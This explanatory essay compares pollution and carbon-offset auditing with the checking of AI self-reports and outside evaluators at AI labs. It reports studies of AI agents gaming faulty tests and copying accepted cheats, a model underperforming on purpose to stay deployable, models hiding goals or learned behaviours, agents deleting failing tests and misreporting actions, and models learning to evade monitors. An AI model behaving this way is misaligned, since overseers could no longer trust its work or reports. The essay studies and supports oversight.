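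The audits measured ammonia, dissolved and suspended solids, and two indicators of how much oxygen the waste would consume in water, and dust, sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides in air. None of these is a greenhouse gas. Each reading was also a concentration at one moment, while an emissions verifier checks a yearly total calculated from records. The experiment still shows how auditors respond to incentives, but because of these differences, the 29% can't be used to estimate how many carbon reports are false.

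### The same auditors under two systems

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings at plants in the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than at plants in the old one. More honest firms joining the new system therefore can't explain the improvement. Extra income making firms more careful can't explain it either, since that would have improved their work at both groups of plants.

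The two systems differed in how an audit firm could profit. Under the ordinary system, a plant could replace a strict auditor, and a reputation for leniency attracted customers. Under the new one, the plant couldn't dismiss its auditor, and the fee didn't depend on a favorable result. The higher fee mostly covered real work, since the researchers estimate that proper measurements added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while its pay rose by only 21,000.

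The same comparison still shows an improvement when limited to readings that had backchecks, but there were far fewer of these readings, so the improvement could be due to chance.

The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, since every plant in the new system got all of them. With only 473 plants, the researchers could not have tested the parts separately with useful precision. They also expected the parts to depend on each other:

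- With backchecks but no assignment, a plant could still look for a lenient auditor.
- With assignment but too low a fee, the auditor couldn't afford to do the work.
- With a higher fee but no backchecks, the auditor could keep the extra money or share it with the plant.

Two findings suggest that payment from a central pool was not the whole explanation. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, with no such jump at the other plants. Firms also reported more accurately at plants under the ordinary system after one of their clients in that system was backchecked, apparently because they realized it could happen again. Both findings are weaker evidence than the main results because the researchers did not randomize either change separately.

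The reform seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. But the experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the staff doing backchecks might have started colluding with the auditors.

### Ninety-five offset projects

Developers of offset projects usually choose and pay their own auditors too. In an editorial in *Science*, Giles and Coglianese (2025) argued that such auditors cannot guarantee the quality of offset credits. Cynthia Giles is a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Cary Coglianese is a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania.

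They think two kinds of bias are at work. One is financial, since an auditor who rejected most of a developer's credits would probably not find more work. The other is self-serving bias, an unconscious tendency to read evidence in one's own favor. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, Giles describes laboratory studies in which auditors favored even a hypothetical client. In one experiment, having to explain their reasoning to a panel increased their bias.

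Offset audits leave a lot of room for this. Giles counted more than 100 judgments in a single audit, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). For example, an auditor may have to decide whether a developer's forecast of logging is reasonable.

Coglianese and Giles looked at who had audited 95 forest, rice and cookstove projects on Verra's registry. Verra or peer-reviewed research had already found that these projects received far too many credits. According to the researchers' summary, reprinted in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, the projects had gone through 305 audits, and 21 of Verra's 33 approved auditors had worked on at least one. Four auditors signed off on the Kariba forest project, one of the best-known cases, which received as many as 30 times the credits it deserved.

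Verra objected that the researchers had chosen projects they already knew were bad, and that these made up less than 4% of the projects it had validated. It also said that only four auditors were responsible for most of the problematic validations. Some cases involved alleged fraud by the developer, and Verra considers it unfair to blame auditors for that. It had suspended four auditors over 37 rice projects. Verra also pointed out that the party seeking certification usually pays in other industries too, and asked, "Who else would?"

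The auditors' trade association also complained of selective sampling. It added that auditors check whether a project follows the registry's rules, while the registry is responsible for issuing credits.

Coglianese and Giles answered that they had never presented the sample as representative. They had wanted to know whether a few bad firms approved the worst projects or the problem was more widespread. They argued that the arrangement creates a conflict of interest even if other industries use it too. They also noted that offset sellers often promote auditors as guarantors of quality, a much larger role than the one the association described.

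The sample answers their narrow question fairly well, but it is weak evidence that the payment system caused the over-crediting. Every project on the registry had passed an audit, so the sample excluded any that auditors had stopped. Many firms would also have been involved by chance. If each of the 95 projects had picked one auditor at random from 33 equally busy firms, about 31 firms would have worked on at least one. To isolate the effect of payment, researchers would need to compare these projects with similar ones that did not choose their own auditors.

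Verra's figure of four auditors is also inconclusive. Those four may simply be the largest firms, and Verra counted only validations (the initial approvals of projects), while the 305 audits also include later checks.

The registry's rules are also partly to blame. If they allow an inflated baseline, an honest auditor who applies them correctly will approve too many credits no matter who pays. The economist Danny Cullenward told Drilled that third-party verification is "effectively window dressing" in that situation.

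### Safeguards and their gaps

The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) sets a quality standard for offset credits. Its *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026) collects a working group's proposals for overseeing auditors. The group included registries, auditing firms and project developers, and not all members agreed with every proposal. The table combines safeguards from that report with others already in use. The gaps listed in the last column are partly inferences.

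| Safeguard | Example | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Accreditors inspect an auditor's procedures and watch some of its audits | It covers the firm's competence, not the accuracy of every report |
| Rotation | Gujarat's limit of three years in a row at one plant | The next auditor also wants to be hired again |
| Limits on other services | ICVCM's working group proposed a ban on advising audit clients, including through affiliates | The audit fee is still a reason to please the client |
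| Payment before the result | The same group proposed that auditors collect much of their fee early | Future work still depends on the client |
| Review by a registry or regulator | Verra's staff review every audit, and Quebec's government rechecks every emitter's report | Reviewers who see only documents can miss forged ones, and Verra earns more when projects claim more credits |
| Assignment by someone else | Random assignment in the Gujarat experiment | Whoever assigns the auditor may also want a particular result |

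Certification, rotation and a limit on workload were not enough on their own in Gujarat's ordinary system, where about 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant. The threat of losing certification is also weak if nobody repeats the measurements, because the regulator is unlikely to learn that a report is false.

When Drilled asked the United Nations body for the Paris Agreement's carbon market about the conflict of interest, its main answer was nevertheless accreditation. The body's rules require auditors to analyze threats to their own impartiality, but Drilled points out that they don't address developers choosing and paying the auditors.

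Rotation can even help a developer who wants a more lenient auditor. The developer could drop an auditor who was about to reject its credits and start again with another. ICVCM's working group therefore proposed that projects be barred from changing auditors while the first one still has unresolved findings.

Several critics want auditors assigned at random. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) recommends drawing them from a qualified pool. In 2024 the ratings firm Renoster proposed a similar pool, with auditors paid from a global fund and given bonuses for finding excess credits. Verra replied that random assignment would be complicated, and that using an auditor from another region could double the cost of an audit.

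Cost is a reasonable concern, because there are few qualified auditors. ICVCM counted about 80 auditors across 14 offset programs in 2025, and only 11 of those auditors had approval from five or more. In the Gujarat study, by contrast, all the plants were in two regions of the state, and more auditors volunteered for the new system than the researchers could use.

Renoster's proposed bonus could also create the opposite bias, because an auditor who earns more by finding excess credits has a reason to find too many. The Gujarat scheme avoided this by rewarding agreement with a second measurement, but no one can take a second measurement of how much forest would have disappeared without a project.

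One registry, Isometric, already chooses and pays the auditors, using money from credit buyers. Buyers who care about the climate want accurate credits, but those who only want to meet a target may prefer cheap ones. Giles told Drilled that Isometric's approach matters less as a solution than as an admission by insiders that the conflict is real.

ICVCM's working group concluded that changing who pays does not by itself make an auditor impartial, and that either arrangement could work with strong enough controls. Some of its members had an interest in keeping the current system, but the Gujarat results don't contradict the group's conclusion, because that reform changed other things along with who paid.

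### When payment matters most

Payment by the client might be most harmful when an auditor has to use judgment and nobody repeats the measurement. The main cases fit only part of that explanation:

| Case | Who chose and paid the auditor? | Room for judgment | Did anyone repeat the work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary system | The plant | Small | No | About 29% of readings falsely compliant |
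| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, from a central pool | Small | 20% of readings | About 5% falsely compliant |
| Beijing, reports for 2015 | The firm | Small | At about a third of firms | No manipulation found |
| Offset projects on Verra's registry | The developer | Large | No, though staff reviewed the documents | Serious over-crediting in at least 95 projects |

Auditors can report falsely even when they have no room for judgment. In Gujarat's ordinary system, where firms chose and paid their auditors, there was a standard procedure for measuring dust in a chimney, but many auditors apparently skipped it and made up the number. Firms in Beijing also chose and paid their verifiers, but frequent backchecks found no manipulation. These two cases suggest, but don't prove, that repeated measurement matters more than who pays. Beijing also had experts rate the verifiers' reports, and its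 market covered different activities under a different government.

Repeating a check is most useful when it produces new evidence. Forged coal tests in China fooled at least one verifier, according to that verifier, and a second firm reading the same certificates could have made the same mistake. A second laboratory could have retested the coal only if someone had kept a sample before the plant burned the rest.

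Room for judgment matters mainly because it makes a repeat check less conclusive. If an auditor reports dust at 90% of the limit and a backcheck finds three times the limit, the regulator has good reason to investigate, though emissions can change in ten days. But if one auditor expects a forest to lose 2% of its trees a year and another expects 1%, both may be honest, so the regulator can't easily punish either.

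In such cases, a developer gains from choosing its auditor even if nobody lies. In the invented 100,000-hectare forest from earlier, loggers cleared 0.5% in a year. Suppose that five honest auditors would accept assumed clearing rates without the project of up to 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3%. A developer who can choose among them will pick the one who accepts 3% and receive 1,000,000 credits. With a randomly assigned auditor, it would receive 600,000 on average, a reduction of 400,000 without any backchecks. But random assignment would only partly solve the problem if most auditors were too generous. If loggers would have cleared 1% without the project, the developer would deserve only 200,000 credits, a third of what it would receive on average.

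In a passage that Drilled quotes, Coglianese and Giles similarly contrast offsets with pollution-allowance markets that monitor emissions in real time, where measurement is far more reliable. Most plants in the EU's carbon market fall in between because they calculate their emissions from fuel records. A second party can reweigh a delivery of coal, but someone still has to judge whether the samples were representative.

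By inference, the same distinction applies to those who check AI self-reports. If a checker confirms that all 212 tests passed, someone else can rerun them on a saved copy of the program. If the checker decides that an agent gave its real reason for refusing a task, a second checker may reasonably disagree. The developer has more to gain from choosing a sympathetic checker in the second case, so independent selection matters more there.

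Planting errors is also a way to test a checker's judgment when its ordinary cases have no known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which the person paying a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A carbon registry could send auditors an invented project with an inflated baseline, and an AI developer could mix known false reports in with real ones. Either could then count how many planted errors each checker caught, as long as the checker couldn't tell which cases were planted.

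## Who checks AI self-reports, and how independent are they?

Other AI models do much of the routine checking, and the developer usually chooses them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators mostly test the developers' claims, not the models' own reports. The developers choose the evaluators, decide how much they can see, and have a say in what they may publish.

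### When two checkers share a blind spot

Suppose two AI graders each miss 10% of false reports. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 1% of false reports (10% × 10%). If they miss exactly the same reports, adding the second grader still leaves 10% undetected.

Most pairs of graders probably fall somewhere in between. If m is the share that each grader misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), then:

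share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, the two graders would both miss 55 of 1,000 false reports. That is fewer than the 100 a single grader would miss, but a developer who assumed independence would expect only ten.

A developer can measure the correlation between two graders' misses by giving both graders the same planted false reports. If each grader misses 100 out of 1,000 reports and both miss the same 40, the correlation is one third.

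Different models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, models that picked among them at random would agree only a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies. Those were exam-style questions, so the correlation may be different for grading reports, but a grader is evidently not independent just because it comes from another company.

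A grader may also favor its own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models scored their own text higher than other text that people considered equally good. The models tested are now old, and current ones may differ.

A model can still be strict with a copy of itself. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 programs that cheated on a test, although the same model had been writing such cheats. A reviewer that rejected everything would have scored even better, so this number alone doesn't show good judgment. The reviewer had an explicit rule and could read the code, where the cheating was visible. The AI judges in the earlier AppWorld tests had only transcripts, and even the best did little better than guessing.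 The evidence available to a grader may matter as much as which model it is.

### Agents that learn from each other's cheating

Vaid mainly studied whether cheating spreads among agents that work together. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions prohibited cheating on the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

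Because the test was faulty, an honest agent could either submit correct code that failed it or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass. Its "passed" result was much like a false self-report, since it suggested that the program worked.

In most of the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with labels for whether the system had accepted it. The figures below come from several experiments, so comparisons between them are approximate:

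| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid's conclusion that rejecting a cheat offers little protection seems slightly too pessimistic, because 34% is far below 94%. But 34% is also about five times the rate among agents working alone, even though the reviewer had caught almost every cheat.

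There are two likely reasons. First, acceptance seems to act as permission, and agents often cited it in their reasoning. In one experiment, 30 of 68 agents who had not seen anyone else cheat did so when told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with four of 68 who were not told this. Second, the record gives agents a working method, which remains useful after a rejection.

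Warnings worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. When an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test, 20% still cheated if the cheat was unlabeled, compared with 82% if it was labeled "accepted".

Cheating could also carry over to another task. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

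Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task. All the experiments used programming problems with a planted fault, and in most of them Vaid also planted the first cheat.

A checker might become more lenient after seeing others accept false reports. Vaid did not test this, but the concern is reasonable because a checker that reads the same shared record gets the same signal about what the group tolerates. Two checkers whose errors were initially unrelated could then start making the same ones. This suggests that each AI checker should start with a fresh context containing the task, the rules and the log, but not other checkers' verdicts. The independent reviewer of an EU verifier's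 file serves a similar purpose.

Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested that yet.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

People still have to decide whether the AI graders are any good, and a developer's own staff may not be impartial. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive information but cannot veto METR's reports.

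A company that can't veto a report can still redact much of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which evidence was missing, but readers can't check how well the missing evidence supports those conclusions.

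METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An auditor in Gujarat's ordinary system who reported a similar finding might have lost the client.

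Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. METR's published disagreement is some evidence that it is not too close to Anthropic. But Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and the disagreement doesn't answer that objection. An EU power plant can change its verifier, but the law requires it to have one.

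Anthropic's criteria state that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced the arrangement, it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

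OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. The pilot looks much more restrictive than what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, one of the four, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

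The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
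| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Information from staff interviews needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The limit on Transluce is serious because a developer's newest models are usually internal at first, so the public may learn nothing from this pilot about the models that need the most scrutiny. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes safeguards. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and Transluce can publish a list of the access it requested and the requests OpenAI refused.

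Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening for conflicts could make the work more independent, but the approval requirement could also let OpenAI keep out someone it considers too critical.

Apollo Research can likewise explain publicly how redactions limited its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the deal. Less than two months earlier, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that meaningful testing requires the same access an employee has, a standard the pilot does not meet.

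METR has the broadest of the four assignments: it will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms and welcomes the choice of evaluators, but agrees that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment.

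The fourth organization, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of AI models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent evaluation. Such work can make a model safer, but it doesn't count as verification for readers outside the company.

These agreements improve on earlier terms in at least one respect. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes terms that required evaluators to get the company's approval before publishing. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, apart from redactions and the ban on results about internal models. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI offered to pay all evaluators, though some declined, and never tied payment to the result.

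The pilots are still shorter than some researchers recommend. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organization, calls for continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

### Do the evaluators test the models' own reports?

None of these evaluators works mainly on measuring how often a model's self-reports are false. METR's November assessments at Anthropic concerned the pace of research and a claim in the company's risk report. Checking a developer's claim that its model is safe is different from checking the model's claim that it ran a test.

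Three of the OpenAI projects come closer:

- Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. If those tests miss false reports, Transluce could find out, but it is checking the tests first and the model second.
- Apollo Research will assess four claims, including that OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning if the model were trying to undermine its safeguards. That bears on whether written reasoning is a useful record.
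- METR will search samples of a model's work during training for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. These could include false reports.

METR also recently worked with OpenAI on a stress test in which people checked OpenAI's automated AI monitors. The two organizations have provisionally agreed on another assessment.

Verification may suit AI self-reports better than it suits developers' claims. If an AI reports that "all 212 tests passed", a checker with the log can confirm or refute it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to produce new evidence instead and publish as much of it as possible.

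Cotra adds that outsiders can use published evidence to evaluate the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Redacting that evidence weakens the safeguard.

### A proposal for professional auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a permanent system to replace these separate deals. Auditors would verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with agreed standards, using confidential information. The proposal has four levels of assurance:

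- Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for all developers of the most capable systems.
- Level 2 involves more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

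Even level 4 would not by itself guarantee that a model's self-reports are true, because a company could believe its model's false reports and pass them on without meaning to deceive. Auditors would have to test the model's reports separately, though the proposal includes unintended model behavior among the risks they should cover.

The proposed rules on independence resemble those for emissions verifiers and offset auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

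They propose an accreditation program and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Audit findings would expire when their assumptions no longer held, for instance after a major change to the model.

Several contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from such a system. That isn't a reason to dismiss the proposal, but people outside these organizations should help write the standards.

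Current law requires much less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how involved outside evaluators were in their catastrophic risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use any. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to outside evaluations of their riskiest models, with some exceptions. Neither creates a license for evaluators like the one EU emissions verifiers need.

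### How the arrangements compare

The table rates the arrangements for AI on accreditation and on three parts of the Gujarat reform: independent assignment, independent payment and backchecks. The ratings are inferences from the published terms:

| Arrangement | Independent assignment | Independent payment | Backchecks | Accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI graders inside a developer | No | No | Only if the developer arranges them | No |
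| METR at Anthropic | No | Yes, by Anthropic's criteria | None announced | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | No | No | None announced | No |
| The four evaluators at OpenAI | No | Transluce takes no fee | None announced | No |
| The auditing proposal | Partly, through limits on shopping for auditors | Not settled | Partly, through oversight of auditors | Yes |

Current practice does best on payment, because some evaluators take no money from the developer. But even unpaid evaluators have a reason to avoid offending the company if they want to keep their access.

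The lack of backchecks may be the more serious gap, since Gujarat's auditors often reported falsely despite having certificates. Regrading AI transcripts should be easier than remeasuring chimney dust, because a stored transcript doesn't change between visits. A second evaluator could grade a random fifth of the transcripts the first reviewed, without seeing the first evaluator's conclusions. The second evaluator would need the same access as the first, and the developer currently decides who gets it.

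## Where does the comparison between emitters and AI systems break down?

Emissions rules assume that the reporter is a firm that can lose money, files one report a year and will probably still exist when the next one is due. None of this is true of an AI system. Some differences make its reports easier to check, because a checker can rerun a model from an earlier point. Others make checking harder, because developers replace their models every few months and checkers may have less information than the model does. The largest difference is that a developer can retrain a model, which can make its reports more honest or teach it to hide more.

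### Retraining instead of fines

A regulator can fine a plant for understating its emissions, and the fine deters this if the operator expects to lose more by lying than it gains. A model has no money to lose, but its developer can retrain it, which changes how every copy of the new version behaves. The developer can therefore try to train the model to be honest rather than rely on penalties to deter lying.

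Retraining can also backfire, because a model trained against a monitor that looks for misconduct can learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping, according to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) and the later studies cited in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). A model could therefore learn to cheat without anyone intending it, whereas someone had to write Volkswagen's cheating software.

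OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid this problem by grading a model's report separately from its work. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to write a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores the confession only for honesty.

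When a model admits it broke a rule, the reward for its answer doesn't fall, and the reward for the confession affects only the confession. This should avoid the flaw in the HFC-23 credits, since training doesn't reinforce rule-breaking just because the model later admits it.

A model that can fool the grader of its answers might also fool the grader of its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that lying in a confession will usually earn less reward than honesty. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so training favors cheating. Denying the cheat in the confession might also work 50% of the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and the grader can easily verify that. Training favors an honest confession if it earns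 the reward more than 50% of the time.

OpenAI tested this argument by using the same weak grader for answers and confessions. The tasks set an exact word count for each sentence, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the grader accepted them. Its answers followed the instructions less and less often, but its confessions became more accurate and by the end disclosed nearly all of its failures.

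Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of violations that it failed to confess would be higher. If it broke instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. OpenAI found that almost all the misses came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Rewarding honesty does little to make a model report mistakes it hasn't noticed.

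Confessions seem to reveal a model's actions more reliably than its reasons. In one test, the model learned that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Its confessions appeared to get worse after a newer round of training. In most of the failed confessions, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it did so to stay under 50%.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with written reasoning as evidence for a monitor. In tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, the monitor did worse in many cases with confessions than with written reasoning. They warn that a model might confess honestly to what the developer asks about but not to problems that nobody thought to ask about. A confession also comes too late to prevent the misconduct it describes.

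### Teaching models to reveal hidden goals

Training a model to admit small mistakes can make it more honest about much more serious matters. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave the model longer tasks, with instructions that included a goal to keep confidential. One task was to plan a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address.

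Without the extra training, the model denied having a secret goal. After the training, questioning the model almost perfectly separated the runs that had a secret goal from those that didn't. The F1 score, which combines the share of secret goals detected with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. The model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. But it still pursued the secret goals about as successfully as before.

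The result may not apply to goals a model acquires in training. In this experiment the model could read its goal in its instructions, but it might be unable to describe a goal it had learned. Revealing the goal also meant disobeying an instruction, and the training made the model less obedient in general. When its standing instructions conflicted with a user's request, it followed the standing instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of the apparent honesty may therefore have been disobedience, although Li and colleagues doubt this was the main cause.

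In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviors it learned in training. They trained the adapter on hundreds of models with planted behaviors. A checker could attach it for an audit and remove it afterward.

The adapter was tested on the 56 AuditBench models, which had learned not to admit their hidden behaviors. An investigating agent with the adapter, allowed ten guesses per model, identified the behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

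The adapter also produced false admissions. Two models from another study had learned to underperform deliberately, and with the adapter they mentioned this kind of behavior in 33% of their answers. Models that didn't underperform still mentioned it in 15.8% of theirs, so a single admission is weak evidence.

The adapter could reveal behaviors without revealing the goal behind them. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on a replica of the model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise, which had learned to exploit a reward model's biases. With the adapter, the replica reported 16 of its 52 behaviors, compared with two without it. It never reported the goal that connected them, which was to score well with the reward model.

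### Running the same moment again

A checker can restore an AI system's model, instructions and files to an earlier point and let it continue, which is close to rerunning past events under different conditions. Checkers can't do this with a power plant, because it can't burn the same coal again under a different manager.

Replays are especially useful for testing stated reasons. Suppose an agent deleted some failing tests and blames a deadline in its instructions. It deletes the tests in 40 of 100 replays from just before the deletion, but in only ten of another 100 with the deadline removed. At most about ten of the 40 deletions would have happened without the deadline, so roughly 30 or more depended on it. That supports the agent's explanation as a general account of its behavior, but it can't show whether the original deletion also depended on the deadline.

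Replays can also test someone else's explanation of a failure. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a reviewing model reads the transcript of a failed task and names one step where a different action would have put the agent back on course. Software resets the environment to its exact state before that step, performs the new action and lets the agent continue alone. The reviewer's score is the share of replays in which the agent completes the task, so a plausible explanation scores badly if it doesn't lead to a working fix.

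*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) applies a similar method to real incidents. The researchers restaged each incident alongside a control that differed only in the hazard. They ignored the agents' own accounts because agents misreport their actions. Whether an incident happened again depended mostly on the environment and the task, not on which model was running. Replacing the model after an incident may therefore leave the cause in place.

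Five models caused harm in 85% to 98% of the sessions chosen for closer study, partly because the researchers chose incidents in which the same model had already caused harm in at least two of three sessions. In 164 sessions, the agents never named the hazard before acting. An agent that never noticed a hazard can't reliably explain afterward why it took the risk.

Replays also helped Anthropic correct its first account of its cybersecurity incidents. The later analysis, described in noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, used resampled transcripts, separate questions and readings of activations.

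A different kind of replay reproduces the original output word for word. This is hard even with the same model and input, because computers round their calculations, so the order of the steps can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. In a language model, a rounding difference can change a word, and every later word depends on that word.

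Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list six obstacles to exact replay and think developers could overcome them all. For example, a developer would have to record the random numbers the model used to choose its words. The developer might also have to rerun the other requests the chips handled at the same time, because some models route a request differently depending on what else they are processing.

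An exact replay can prove that a particular model produced a transcript from a particular input, so it could expose a developer who had edited the model's words. It can't show that those words are true, because a model that falsely reported 212 passing tests would produce the same false report again. But a model can't recognize an exact replay and behave differently, as it might in a staged test, because the input is identical to the original.

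The developer has to keep the old model and every prompt, and some prompts may contain medical records or trade secrets. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model, so privacy is the bigger obstacle. They suggest keeping the data for only a few days or letting customers store their own. A few days would be too short for cases like the January break-in that Anthropic didn't find until August.

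Outsiders also need the developer's permission to run a replay. A letter from Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic to publish the results of its resampling experiments on the first three incidents. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. This access would help METR assess Anthropic's replays, but METR would also need access to the models to run its own.

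### More reports and shorter careers

The EU's carbon market receives a little over 12,000 emissions reports a year. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, about 40,000 times as many.

A checker can measure calibration more easily for an AI system than for a plant's operator because the AI system produces more statements to check. The operator files one report a year, so a verifier could spend a whole career with the same plant and see only about 40 reports. An AI system can produce hundreds of graded statements in a day.

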